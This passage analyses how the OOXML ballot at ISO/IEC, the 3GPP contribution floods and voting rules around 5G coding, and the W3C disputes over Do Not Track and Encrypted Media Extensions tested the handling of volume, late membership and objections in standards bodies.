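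The late-joining members did make SC 34's other work harder. Under JTC 1's rules, a ballot failed if more than half of the participating members did not return it. Countries with no opinion could abstain, which counted as returning the ballot. Holman said he needed 20 replies per ballot from the 38 participating members, but on 30 September he had seven. The XML Guild's request for liaison status had to go to the members three times. Holman warned repeatedly that work would "grind to a halt" and asked countries that had joined only for OOXML to go back to being observers.

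Updegrove (2007), in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, blamed the newcomers. He found that only one new member had replied to any of three failed ballots, and by his count two would have passed without the extra members. A reader disputed this in the comments, saying that two would have failed even among the original thirty members, many of whom had hardly voted since they approved ODF in 2006. By either count, at least one ballot failed because of the larger membership. The older members' silence was clearly part of the problem too, since seven replies would not have been half of the original thirty either.

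ISO's rules let the secretariat report a persistently inactive participating member to ISO's chief executive, who would send a reminder and then demote the country to observer if it did not respond satisfactorily. This rule applied only after a member had been inactive, so it could not have kept a country from joining for one vote. Updegrove considered a six-month wait before new members could vote, but worried that it would shut out countries that had learned of a standard late and had a real interest in it. Three-quarters of the world's countries did not yet belong to SC 34, and many were only starting to take part in standards work.

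By September 2008, SC 34 had recovered and was meeting in Korea and deciding how to maintain OOXML. But the stall had held up work on unrelated standards for several months, and the volunteers who had written those standards had no part in the dispute that caused it.

### A thousand comments in five days

The fast track continued after the draft failed its first ballot. Countries had sent 3,500 comments with their votes, and JTC 1 arranged a meeting in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to agree on changes to the draft. Countries would then have 30 days to change their votes.

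Only the 87 countries that had responded in September could take part in this stage, and each kept the status it had then, as Alex Brown, who ran the meeting, explained in Brown (2007), *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting*. Without that freeze, OOXML's supporters could have passed the first test without changing anyone's mind. If thirteen more observers that had already voted yes had upgraded their membership, the count would have been 30 to 15. Edge had warned that observers might do this.

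Removing duplicates cut the 3,500 comments by about 70%, to 1,027 separate points, and Ecma proposed a response to each. This was a useful defence against repetition, but in five eight-hour days the delegates would still have had little more than two minutes per point. The meeting had 104 delegates from 32 national bodies, according to a delegate's account that LXer syndicated.

The delegates soon saw that they would not finish. Updegrove, who spent the week talking to delegates outside the room, reported in *Showdown in Geneva* (2008) that they had discussed and voted on 63 points individually and accepted another 126 minor corrections. The IEC's newsletter, quoted in NZOSS's *IEC & ISO prove openness and consensus maintained in ballot resolution meeting*, gave a smaller figure for the resolutions that resulted, with 32 passed unanimously, seven by consensus and four by majority. By either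 account, the delegates left between 800 and 900 responses undiscussed.

The delegates agreed to settle those responses by written vote. Each delegation could vote on any response individually and choose a default of yes, no or abstain for the rest. By Updegrove's provisional tally, six delegations chose yes as their default, four chose no, 18 abstained, and four refused to register a vote. Since abstentions didn't count, the responses that depended on the default passed six to four.

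Updegrove argued that JTC 1's rules allowed only participating members to vote at such a meeting, and among them the vote on the default was tied four to four. Brown, who had let every delegation vote, replied under the article that it contained "surprising inaccuracies" about the ballot and the rules. Some delegations may also have voted individually on many responses, so the six-to-four result doesn't show how much support each change had.

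The bigger problem was that delegates had not examined what they were adopting. Frank Farance, who led the US delegation, told Updegrove that almost every response they did discuss had needed revision. He thought that, in his own field, accepting the rest unchanged would be worse than rejecting them. The United States voted no on the default, even though it had supported OOXML in September. Microsoft's *The Open XML Ballot Resolution Meeting (BRM) Was An Unqualified Success* described the same week as one of consensus among all the national bodies. ISO more carefully said that delegates had discussed the points countries considered priorities, such as accessibility and date formats, and had voted on the others by a method the meeting had agreed to.

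A 6,000-page document has many faults to find, and careful reviewers in different countries will find different ones, so the 1,027 points were not all a comment flood. Some of the volume may have been coordinated. Microsoft's French managers complained that the national body, AFNOR, had put forward more than 120 pages of comments from a single company, evidently IBM, without debating them, though an AFNOR official denied this. But the length of the draft and the fixed five-day meeting would have overwhelmed the delegates even without a campaign. The one remedy Brown's guidance offered countries if time ran out was to vote against the draft.

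### Three countries decide it

Few of them used that remedy. When the 30 days ended on 29 March, OOXML had passed both tests.

| | In favour | Against | Abstained | Share that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members, September 2007 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 53% in favour (66.7% needed) |
| Participating members, March 2008 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 75% in favour |
| All countries, September 2007 | 51 | 18 | 18 | 26% against (25% allowed) |
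| All countries, March 2008 | 61 | 10 | 16 | 14% against |

Fourteen participating members had changed their votes. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Korea, Norway and the United Kingdom went from no to yes. Finland, Slovenia, and Trinidad and Tobago went from abstaining to yes, and France went from no to abstaining. Kenya and Turkey went from yes to abstaining, and Venezuela went from yes to no.

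After the September result, five participating members switching from no to yes would have been enough for the draft to pass both tests. Seven switched. If any three of them had kept their original votes, the draft would have had 21 of 32 votes, or 65.6%, and failed.

The eleven late upgrades did not decide the vote. By March, eight of those countries supported OOXML, Ecuador and Venezuela opposed it, and Turkey abstained. Without those eleven, the remaining participating members favoured the draft by 16 to 6, or 73%, so it would still have passed. The upgrades made it slightly harder to defeat, since three of the seven converts would have had to keep their original votes, instead of two. The countries with no status in JTC 1 did not decide the second test either, since without them 18% of the votes would have been negative.

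The remaining possibility is that companies packed committees inside the established members, but the evidence for this is much thinner. EDRi relayed a complaint that many Microsoft partners had joined the Swiss committee shortly before its debate. Switzerland voted yes both times. People also complained about the process in Germany, Portugal, the Netherlands and the United States. Three participating members could have changed the result, so packing three national committees might have been enough, but the complaints do not establish that packing decided the vote.

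The countries that switched did not all do so for the same reason. In Finland, about 40 experts argued for five hours without quite reaching consensus, and the chair then decided on yes. An adviser at the Finnish body told ABC News (*Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*) that software companies had not changed their positions, but that central and local government representatives thought the Geneva changes had improved the draft enough. That is how a second vote should work, but France's switch looks worse. Several participants told Diaz and colleagues that the change by AFNOR, the French standards body, followed political instructions, after lobbying that included dinner invitations, threats about jobs and calls to senior managers at large companies.

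Norway's committee had grown from six or seven members, all against OOXML, to about thirty. Most of the enlarged committee still wanted to keep the country's no vote, but the national body's management changed it to yes. Management did not need a packed committee to do this. *News flash* (Leenaars, 2008) reports that the committee's chair protested. Thirteen of the committee's 23 remaining members resigned that October, so Norway lost people who knew the subject.

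### Four appeals and few new rules

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and the IEC advised against taking the appeals further, arguing that the process had followed JTC 1's rules and that the national bodies were responsible for their own votes. The two organisations' technical boards then voted, and the appeals "failed to garner sufficient support", according to the announcement quoted in NISO's *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008). ISO published the standard in November 2008.

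This answer did not address whether delegates had examined the undiscussed responses, or whether the draft was any good. In September 2008, representatives of public bodies in Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use. This did ISO real harm, because its standards are voluntary until somebody adopts them.

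Germany's national body, which had voted yes, found no serious breach of the rules but thought the fast track needed amending. The changes that followed were modest. In November 2008, JTC 1 resolved that it could not insist on a single standard in each field and that countries should judge each proposal on its merits. Its group on procedures recommended principles for future meetings like the one in Geneva. A single meeting should consider all the comments, admit every national body whether or not it had voted, and give each an equal say. Updegrove was dismayed because these principles largely endorsed how the Geneva meeting had been run. They did not address late membership upgrades or drafts too long to review in the time allowed.

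Late-joining members can still influence a vote in the main ways they could in 2007. The current ISO/IEC rules let a country switch between observing and participating at any time, and the two voting thresholds have not changed.

Sweden's standards body, SIS, addressed the problem more directly by requiring members to take part in the work before they can vote. That rule would have stopped most of the 23 newcomers without raising the fee or asking who their business partners were. A more patient company could still get around it by sending someone to a few meetings first. Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, claimed that the Swedish memo had already advised partners to attend a couple more meetings so that their arrival would look less suspicious.

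SIS's fix applies only in Sweden. ISO leaves national bodies to deal with the packing of their own committees, as Leenaars complained at the time, and unlike some American rules, it does not cap one interest's share of a committee's votes. During the OOXML ballot, Sweden counted its members' votes, Finland's chair decided after a debate, and Norway's management overrode its committee, yet each country's vote was supposed to carry equal weight. EDRi quoted an open letter from Geir Isene, the head of a Norwegian software company, urging ISO to set and enforce rules for how national bodies decide their votes. The same question arises for ISO's AI committee, SC 42, which is also part of JTC 1 and depends on national votes.

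## How did 3GPP respond to a flood of documents?

Any 3GPP member may submit contributions, so a company that wants to swamp a meeting doesn't have to recruit outsiders. In 2016, while companies were fighting over the design of 5G, the group responsible for its radio signals received 2,000 or more documents per meeting. The next year it began to limit each company to one contribution per agenda item. The limit stopped the crudest way of inflating the numbers, but the total number of documents hardly changed for years.

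### How a contribution becomes part of a standard

3GPP splits its work among three technical specification groups: one for radio access, one for services and overall design, and one for the core network and terminals. Each has several working groups. RAN1, the first radio access working group, handles the physical layer, which includes the codes that protect a signal from errors (*Channel Coding Toward 6G*, 2024).

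A new 3GPP project needs the support of at least four members. Once a specification group has approved it, any member may submit ideas. Lorenzo Casaccia, a vice president for technical standards at the chipmaker Qualcomm, wrote in the company's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership* that delegates then make hundreds or thousands of small decisions on each project, in meetings, side discussions and written exchanges. An editor or moderator keeps track of what they agree on, and the editor later writes it into the specification. He added that the minutes usually list the paper that proposed an idea as "noted" or "not treated", even if the group adopted the idea.

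RAN1 had 2,586 documents at its online meeting in May 2022, and 2,008 of them were left as "not treated" or "available". The group formally approved 21 documents, which were an agenda, a report and 19 letters to other groups. At a meeting in March 2019, it approved 103 of 2,348 documents, but 96 of those were change requests, mostly to fix or clarify existing text. A company can therefore shape a standard without getting any documents approved, or get many approved that make only minor corrections.

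### Why companies count contributions

Contributions are public and carry their authors' names, so it is easy to rank companies by how many they submit. Gu Zhang of the analyst firm ABI Research published such a ranking in RCR Wireless, titled *Huawei, Ericsson, and Nokia are the most active companies contributing to 5G*. It covers nearly 279,000 contributions on 5G technology related to phones and other user devices. Huawei came first with 43,753, followed by Ericsson with 36,375, Nokia with 23,112 and Qualcomm with 18,471. Zhang acknowledged that counting could not identify the leaders on its own, but defended it as a first step.

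Rankings also matter for standard-essential patents, which cover technology that every product following the standard has to use. The working groups that receive the most contributions also write many of the specifications for which companies declare such patents. A reputation as the main author of 5G probably helps a company negotiate licences, even though a contribution count doesn't show whether the company's patents are valid or valuable.

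Governments and journalists use the numbers to compare countries. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reported that China had 185 of 3GPP's 764 members in October 2021, more than any other country. It also reported that China held 36% of the chair and vice chair posts in 3GPP's technical groups, up from 19% in 2017. But it cited researchers who thought such figures exaggerated China's influence. By one measure of patent impact, Ericsson came first and Huawei fifth.

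The results depend heavily on what people count. Electronic Design, summarising a 2018 Wall Street Journal article, reported that Huawei had made 234 contributions to 5G by early 2017 and Ericsson 214, according to the patent developer InterDigital. Those figures rank the two companies in the same order as Zhang's, but clearly cover a much narrower set of documents.

### One proposal becomes several

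In Qualcomm's *Top 5 drawbacks of "contribution counting" in 3GPP* (2017), Casaccia wrote that a company could reward its delegates for the number of papers they submitted and got approved, and that some members had split what would normally be one contribution into several. In response, several working groups had limited each company to one contribution per agenda item. RAN1 has had that limit since 2017.

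RAN1 numbers its documents in sequence through the year, so the numbers give a rough idea of the load before the limit. The April 2016 meeting began at number 2,100 (3GPP, 2016). Early entries in the August list are around 6,079, so the two meetings before August used an average of about 2,000 numbers each. The October list starts at about 8,619, so the August meeting used roughly 2,500. These totals include agendas and letters as well as proposals.

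The October list also has four consecutive papers from Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon on locating low-power devices. They cover a new positioning signal, its configuration, its accuracy, and its power use and complexity. These are separate engineering questions, and nothing in the list shows that the companies split one paper into four to raise their count.

Qualcomm later wrote that the new rules had "virtually put an end" to inflated numbers. That may be true of splitting, but the amount of reading didn't fall. The totals of 2,348 in 2019 and 2,586 in 2022 are about as high as those of 2016. More companies and more topics could explain this, and the totals might have been higher still without the limit.

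### What splitting does, and how companies could get around the cap

Suppose 20 companies are working on a radio link for phone-operated door locks, and their meeting has four agenda items. Each company normally submits one paper per item. Then company A splits each of its papers into five.

| Situation | Papers from A | All papers | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits one paper per item | 4 | 80 | 5% |
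| Only A splits its papers | 20 | 96 | 21% |
| Everyone splits their papers | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| One paper per company per item | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| The same cap, plus an "Others" item without a limit | 20 | 96 | 21% |
| The same cap, but A's three affiliates each count as a company | 12 | 88 | 14% |

A company that splits each of its papers into five adds no new ideas, but it appears to be five times as active as rivals with just as many ideas. If the rivals do the same, nobody gains in the ranking and everybody has five times as many papers to read. The cap on papers removes the incentive to start, so even companies that would like to split their papers have a reason to accept it.

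In the fifth row, A moves its other sixteen papers to a catch-all item. In the sixth, three legally separate companies in the same corporate group each use the full allowance. Both loopholes depend on how the chair words the limit and what the chair accepts.

When papers are capped per agenda item, a longer agenda also gives everyone more slots. Electronic Design reported a disagreement in March 2018 over how many topics to take up at later meetings. Delegates tentatively settled on about 20, more than Ericsson wanted and fewer than Huawei did. Huawei may simply have wanted more features in the standard.

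The cap relies on cooperation too. Fierce Network pointed out in 2017 that members would not necessarily do what a chair asked. Limiting the number of papers also doesn't make them shorter or better, since A could put all five of its chapters into one file.

### The limits for 6G

RAN1 still uses its 2017 rule. For the 6G study, 3GPP's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for the February meeting in Gothenburg allows one contribution per "company/organization/university" on each item unless the chair says otherwise. The agenda doesn't define a company, but at least two groups were not using their affiliates to get extra slots. Huawei and HiSilicon submit their papers jointly, as do ZTE and its affiliate Sanechips.

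The number of documents remains high because so many companies take part. The agenda lists 36 papers on 6G waveforms, each from a different company or partnership, not counting revisions and moderators' summaries. At the first RAN1 meeting on 6G, in August 2025, one agenda item drew 55 contributions, which an employee of the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO summarised in 3GPP's *FL summary#1 on overview of 6GR air interface* (2025).

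Document numbers for the Gothenburg meeting ran to at least 1,531. Reading that many documents at ten minutes each would take 255 hours, and the meeting opened about 224 hours after the submission deadline. Delegates specialise, so none needs to read everything, but most will depend on summaries for topics outside their own. The moderators who write them therefore have considerable influence. In Gothenburg they included employees of Nokia for waveforms, ZTE for channel coding and Huawei for the assumptions used to test proposals. Spreading the job among rival companies is a sensible precaution, and anyone who doubts a summary can check it against the papers.

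RAN2, which works on radio protocols, has stricter rules. In 3GPP's *Agenda* for RAN2's meeting that week, the chair allowed each company 15 papers on 6G, plus one on traffic from mobile AI applications. That averaged one paper for each of the 16 items open for contributions, but companies could choose where to use them. Papers under "Others" items counted towards the total, which closes the loophole in the fifth row of the table. Each paper could contain at most seven proposals, which discourages companies from packing everything into one file, although a company using its full allowance could still make 112.

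A paper with several signatures counted toward the limit of the company that led it. RAN2 was more generous with some remaining 5G work, where its catch-all item allowed each company two papers, plus extra papers if at least three companies signed them. Allowing extra joint papers rewards companies for settling their differences before the meeting, but it also lets friendly companies exceed the limit. The limits did not apply to revisions, documents created during the meeting, or reports by moderators and editors.

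Companies still advertise how many contributions they make. Jio Platforms, an Indian technology company, announced that it had co-contributed 82 technical items to 3GPP's meetings in April 2026, according to TelecomTalk. Signing another company's paper raises the signer's count without giving delegates more to read, so it does much less harm than splitting.

### The critics and the companies they criticise

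Qualcomm has been the main public critic of contribution counting. It competes with the companies at the top of the rankings and owns a large patent portfolio, so it has its own reasons to prefer judgements of quality over a count that ranks it fourth. Casaccia told Fierce Network that he wasn't naming names, which makes his claim about splitting hard to check.

Mobile operators, which have less reason to care about a ranking of equipment makers, made similar complaints. In 2021, four years after RAN1 introduced its cap, 3GPP considered granting votes to members that submitted contributions. In comments in 3GPP's *Voting Rights* (2021), BT warned that the idea would encourage "junk", and T-Mobile USA said it would worsen "the huge problem we have now" with so many papers. Deutsche Telekom expected "dummy contributions" and thought the idea might suit "KPI driven companies", which manage staff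 by numerical targets.

Suspected of flooding 3GPP, Huawei said in 2018 that it followed the organisation's principles and that debate and disagreement among members were common. It was replying to Jan Farjh, Ericsson's head of standardisation, who had said, "We do not intend to flood the process." Huawei had sent 40 delegates to meetings in Chennai that March and Ericsson 25, but Samsung had sent 41. Huawei also spent $14.3 billion on research and development in 2017, more than Ericsson and Nokia combined, and a company with more engineers working on more subjects will naturally have more to submit.

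Approval rates don't suggest that Huawei's papers were unusually poor. In Zhang's figures, 35% of them were approved, compared with 32% for Ericsson, 30% for Qualcomm and 28% overall. However, Qualcomm's objection to counting approvals also applies here. Rohde & Schwarz, which makes test equipment, had the highest rate among the top 20 companies, at 80%, probably more because of the kind of document it submits than the quality of its ideas.

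### Who gets to vote

When a chair resorts to a vote, a proposal needs 71% support, so 30 votes against out of 100 cast, not counting abstentions, are enough to block it. In February 2024, 3GPP capped each corporate group at 16 votes. In a vote of that size, the cap stops one group from blocking a proposal alone, but two groups at the cap could do it together. Before then, ATIS, the American partner organisation, had submitted a paper (listed in WhatTheSpec, a search tool for 3GPP documents) on closely related companies with several memberships.

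A high voting threshold makes it hard to force a decision by packing a group, but it also makes stalling easier. When a small minority keeps objecting to something most members clearly want, 3GPP lets the chair declare a working agreement, a tentative decision that allows work to continue. To challenge it, opponents must request a vote at least a week before the next suitable meeting, rather than just repeat their objection. The agreement stands if it gets 71% of the vote at that meeting.

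3GPP members earn their votes in each group by attending its meetings, so the late upgrades that ISO allowed before the vote on Office Open XML wouldn't work there. A company may vote at the second in-person meeting it attends, as long as it hasn't missed three in a row in between. It can also qualify by attending three regular meetings in a row, including online ones. It loses its vote after missing three in-person meetings in a row, or two regular meetings in a row if at least one was online.

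Corporate groups can spread this effort across their affiliates. Each delegate may represent only one member at a meeting but can represent a different one at the next. As long as every meeting is in person, one delegate could keep three affiliates on the voting list by representing each in turn, because none would miss more than two meetings in a row. The delegate could also cast the absent affiliates' votes, since a voting member may carry proxies for up to five others. 3GPP's procedures describe proxies as sometimes useful for coordinating a large company with several memberships. The cap on group votes limits what a company can gain this way, but the cap is a generous 16 votes.

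### The argument over online attendance

When the pandemic moved 3GPP's meetings online in 2020, attendance no longer earned votes, so companies that had recently joined could not qualify to vote. Members argued for part of 2021 over what should count as commitment when nobody had to travel.

Deutsche Telekom wanted to let every member vote in every group. It expected people to try voting everywhere at first and then do so less. Novamint, a smaller company, also favoured votes for all, with a simple registration for each group, and argued that attendance rules help big companies that can afford to send people to every group. Samsung replied that open voting would make members less willing to compromise, since they could force a vote among people who mostly had no stake in the group's work. Vodafone thought members would trade votes until no technical proposal could pass.

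Apple and BT preferred a simple online check-in. Qualcomm could accept that as a start but suggested that a small fee might make it stricter. Huawei wanted much stricter rules, including perhaps six online meetings in a row to gain a vote, the loss of that vote after a single absence, and a review by 3GPP's coordination group. Nokia agreed with much of this and wanted online attendance to count for less than attendance in person. These would have been strange rules for Huawei to propose if it had been planning to pack groups with little effort. Novamint's point still applies, though, because a large company can meet strict attendance rules more easily than a small one.

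The compromise took effect in March 2022. Stephen Hayes, who chaired the group on working procedures, explained it in *Procedures for the New Age*. Members could earn votes online, but it was slightly harder than in person. Each group paused formal votes for its first two meetings under the new rules so that companies shut out during the pandemic could qualify before voting resumed. Members who could not travel could sometimes get exemptions for missed meetings.

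### How blocs formed over the 5G codes

The biggest dispute of 2016 was about channel coding, which adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. 3G and 4G had used turbo codes for data. For 5G, many companies wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, while Huawei promoted the newer polar codes. The choice affected chip designs and the value of patents.

In August, the LDPC camp included Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel, along with the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi and OPPO. Huawei's allies included Chinese operators as well as Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom. Ericsson and LG were among the companies that wanted to keep turbo codes and use LDPC for the highest speeds. A country's share of 3GPP's members would have been a poor predictor of these alliances.

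Huawei had a technical argument for polar codes. In October 2016, it announced that a field trial with the codes had reached 27 gigabits per second and that they could serve all three main uses planned for 5G (Huawei, 2016). But the trial also used very high radio frequencies, which allow high speeds whatever the code, and the announcement included no comparison with LDPC under the same conditions.

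RAN1 planned to choose the code for broadband data in October and agree on the technical observations behind the choice. *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), signed by supporters of turbo codes (AccelerComm, Ericsson, Orange, IMT, LG, NEC and Sony), quotes that plan from the chair's notes. The argument continued into November, when the group met in Reno. Analysts from Signals Research Group attended and described record numbers of delegates and "an agreement of sorts". According to a participant's comment on 3G4G's *5g new radio nr architecture options* (2016), the delegates chose LDPC for broadband data and polar codes for the control channels, which carry the short messages that coordinate a connection.

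By then, Huawei's coalition had grown. According to the Chinese blogger 阿米尔C, in *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, the companies behind Huawei's final proposal included ZTE, OPPO and Xiaomi, which had all supported LDPC in August. They may have done Huawei a favour, but they could support polar codes for control messages without changing their minds about LDPC for data.

Neither large camp got everything it wanted, and the turbo camp lost its code. The 71% rule helps explain why the other two made a deal, since any camp with 30% of the votes could have blocked a winner-takes-all proposal. By Resnick's standard, this trade would be a bad outcome if each side had merely dropped its objections to the other's code. But there was also a technical case for dividing the work, because polar codes suit short messages. The result has lasted, and the 6G study uses LDPC and polar codes as its baseline, according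 to 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025).

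## What does W3C do when members cannot agree?

Opponents of a proposal in a W3C working group can appeal by filing a formal objection, but they can't block the proposal the way a large minority at 3GPP can. Anyone else can file one too, including people whose employers don't belong to W3C.

For most of W3C's history, its Director, web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, ruled on many of these objections, but a Council now does so. Two long disputes during his tenure tested how W3C handles pressure. One was over Do Not Track, a browser setting meant to limit tracking by advertisers, and the other was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let browsers play copy-protected video.

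### Who can object and who decides

Working groups write W3C's standards. They consist of members' representatives, W3C staff, and experts whom the chair invites with staff agreement. Community groups are open to anyone and can develop proposals, but only a working group can turn a proposal into a standard. A campaign could therefore fill a community group without gaining a vote on the final text.

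W3C intends its working groups to be small, typically fewer than 15 people, and a group's charter may limit how many people each member can send. A chair who has to decide despite dissent should consider which participants share an employer. The chair should also prefer a proposal that nobody strongly opposes to one that a large majority likes but a few people strongly oppose.

When the whole membership votes, related members share one vote. Two members are related if one owns the other, they have the same owner, or they have an employment or consulting contract that affects their work at W3C. This one-vote limit is much stricter than 3GPP's cap of 16 votes per corporate group.

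A formal objection has to explain what is wrong with a decision and should propose a change that would settle the matter. Staff first look for a compromise. If they can't find one, they convene a Council from the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. W3C's members elect most of the people on these two boards. The Council can overrule the objection or uphold it, which cancels the decision. It publishes its reasons but not who took which side. If it has to vote, two people with the same employer who vote the same way count as one vote.

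Members can also appeal a Council decision. If 5% of them, now about 17, support an appeal within a week, the whole membership votes.

Winning an appeal became harder in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* (2025), an appeal now fails if fewer than 5% of members vote. If turnout is below 15%, it needs more than three times as many votes for as against, and if turnout is between 15% and 20%, it needs more than twice as many. Above that, a simple majority is enough. Low turnout is a realistic worry, since the review in which members approved these rules ended with only 23 votes in support (Jia, 2025). Without the higher thresholds, a few recruited members could overturn a decision that most others had never looked at.

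### Two years of argument over Do Not Track

A browser with Do Not Track switched on sent websites a signal asking them not to track the user. The signal was useful only if websites and advertisers agreed on what it required of them. W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group, which included browser makers, privacy advocates and advertisers, began trying to define those requirements in September 2011.

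By July 2013, the group had exchanged thousands of emails and met in person eight times, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), and appeared to be at an impasse. Its charter was about to expire. Its issue numbers had reached at least 151, according to W3C's mailing list archive (2013).

The group had a draft from June, but the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) and other trade bodies submitted a rival text. It would have limited how far companies could keep the addresses of pages a person had visited, but still let them collect and use general labels such as "interested in travel". Someone who switched on Do Not Track and then read about hotels in Lisbon might still have seen travel advertisements on unrelated sites. To stop them, that person would have needed the industry's own opt-out, which the DAA wanted to keep separate, as Out-Law News' *Targeted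 advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard* explains.

The chairs, Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter, received 27 comments on which text to use. On 15 July they rejected the DAA's version as "at odds with our chartered aims and the weight of group consensus", as quoted in W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*. The two texts defined tracking, the handling of data and de-identified data differently, and they limited unique identifiers to different degrees. The chairs found the DAA's first two definitions too narrow, according to HotHardware's *W3C Working Group Rejects Advertiser's Do Not Track Proposal*.

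Schunter and Swire also gave their reasons at length. Their *Explanatory Memorandum* included a section answering the comments that had supported the DAA. That is much more than the IETF's chairs published about standalone ML-KEM, but it still didn't hold the group together.

Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, resigned at the end of July, even though the chairs had just rejected the advertisers' text. The DAA left on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote in the withdrawal letter that the DAA had worked in good faith and supported proposals in line with recommendations from the US administration. He accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedure to impose his own. Although Mayer was on the opposite side, Mastria quoted and agreed with his complaint that "we do not have clear rules of decision".

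Swire (2013) replied the same day, saying that the DAA had picked him as "the most convenient excuse" for leaving, though he shared its frustration at the deadlock. W3C appointed two new co-chairs the next day, one of them from a privacy group, and rejected the DAA's advice to give up. Not every company left with the DAA. One participant told AdExchanger that it had been in the group since 2011 and would keep working on a standard (*Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group*). The group closed in 2019 without finishing a standard.

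### Flood or deadlock?

Several advertising trade bodies coordinated by backing one text, but a joint proposal gives a group less to read than several separate ones would, and 27 comments is a manageable number. Thousands of emails over two years are a lot of work for volunteers, but a group whose members want incompatible things can easily produce that many without a campaign.

A more plausible suspicion is that the advertisers were trying to outlast their opponents. They could keep tracking people as long as there was no standard, so delay did little harm to them and a great deal to the privacy advocates. This gave the advertisers a motive to stall, but it doesn't show that they did. In AdExchanger's *DAA’s Lou Mastria Blasts TPWG Decision*, Mastria said the DAA's text was workable and would have moved the group forward.

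Most of what happened looks like honest deadlock, on terms that favoured the side content with the status quo. Better rules for handling volume would probably not have rescued the standard, because the chairs could choose a text but could not make advertisers honour it. After the July decision, Consumer Watchdog's *Ad Industry Hints It Will Ignore W3C’s Do-Not-Track Recommendation* warned that they might not. The group did lose people with relevant knowledge, as can also happen to a group facing coordinated volume.

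### A petition against copy protection

Film companies use digital rights management (DRM) to encrypt video so that only approved software can play it. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is an interface between a web page and the part of the browser that decrypts the video. It replaced plug-ins that users had to install separately. W3C stressed that EME was not DRM, but critics thought standardising the interface gave DRM a permanent place on the web.

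The FSF, which had run the 2009 email campaign at the IETF, wanted W3C to drop the work altogether. In May 2013 it delivered a petition with more than 22,500 verified signatures, according to its *Oscar awarded to W3C for Best Supporting Role in "The Hollyweb"*. By 2016 the petition had more than 33,000 individual signatures and the backing of 26 organisations, as the Linux news site LWN reported. According to the FSF's *From the Web to the streets*, about 75 people demonstrated outside a W3C reception that March, in what the organisers called the largest protest ever held there.

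W3C invited the free-software community to talks and carried on with EME. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), Berners-Lee argued that W3C had no power to forbid DRM, and that if it refused to work on it, people would still watch DRM-protected films, but with less protection for themselves. This answers the petition's argument and would have been the same answer with another 30,000 signatures, though it will not convince anyone who thinks W3C's approval mattered to the film companies.

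### The covenant

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was a W3C member and could use the formal process. It objected to EME in 2013 without success, then offered to stop opposing it if W3C's members signed a covenant, a binding promise to limit their use of laws against bypassing DRM. Such laws, including section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, can make it illegal to bypass DRM even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Under the covenant, members could use these laws only in combination with another legal claim.

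The covenant would have prevented a studio from suing a researcher merely for breaking the encryption on a film to find a security flaw, though the studio could still have sued someone who broke it and sold copies. EFF (2017) gave another example, software that scans films for flashing lights and warns viewers with epilepsy. No group of people could check every film by hand, but the software would have to bypass the DRM to scan them.

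W3C set up a task force, which worked on the covenant for several months, and members exchanged hundreds of emails. A large majority did not want to accept the covenant or another member's variation of it. EFF then asked other members to object together when the working group's charter next came up for renewal. Le Hégaret (2017), who managed the project for W3C, counted "23 or so objections" to the extension. EFF coordinated this pressure openly, and the organisations it approached were existing members that could judge the covenant for themselves.

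Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorts the objections into seven groups and answers each. Some objections led the editor to make changes, for example by gathering the security limits on decryption software into one section and clarifying how captions would remain available. Berners-Lee supported the aim of the covenant but overruled the demand for it, saying that a minority of members should not block work that W3C had approved without such a condition.

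Under Resnick's idea of rough consensus, an objection should not fail just because only a minority holds it. But Resnick was writing about technical flaws, which exist no matter how many people notice them. The covenant was a promise that members would have to make, so their unwillingness mattered in a way it would not have for a security hole.

### 108 votes to 57

EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the covenant to its members. This is hard to reconcile with W3C's 2016 account, which mentioned a version of the covenant that members had voted on, though EFF may have meant a formal call for consensus. EFF asked W3C to poll members on whether they should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. More than 5% of the membership supported the appeal, but in the ballot W3C held, announced in Mercier (2017), members could vote only on whether they approved of the decision to publish.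 Members who wanted both EME and a covenant could not express that. Resnick had warned that the wording of a question can decide the answer, and the wording here favored the supporters of EME.

The standard's supporters won by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, as W3C (2017) confirmed when it published the standard that September. Excluding abstentions, 65% approved. An FSF statement quoted by LWN (2017) put the membership at 475, so about 39% of members took part. That turnout would have been high enough for a simple majority to decide the appeal even under the 2025 thresholds.

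EFF resigned the same day. Its letter said that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea and wished their employers were on the other side. Members' votes are confidential by default, as EFF complained in Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017). Nobody can therefore check EFF's claim or compare how new and established members voted, a comparison Electronic Frontier Finland made for Office Open XML. Techdirt described the Motion Picture Association of America, one of EME's main backers, as a relatively new member, but one new member does not amount to packing the vote.

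The critics did influence the specification. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, credited them with improving its security, privacy and accessibility, although he called the debate one of the most divisive in W3C's history. The improvements came from specific complaints that the working group could act on. The number of signatures on the petition had no visible effect on the outcome.

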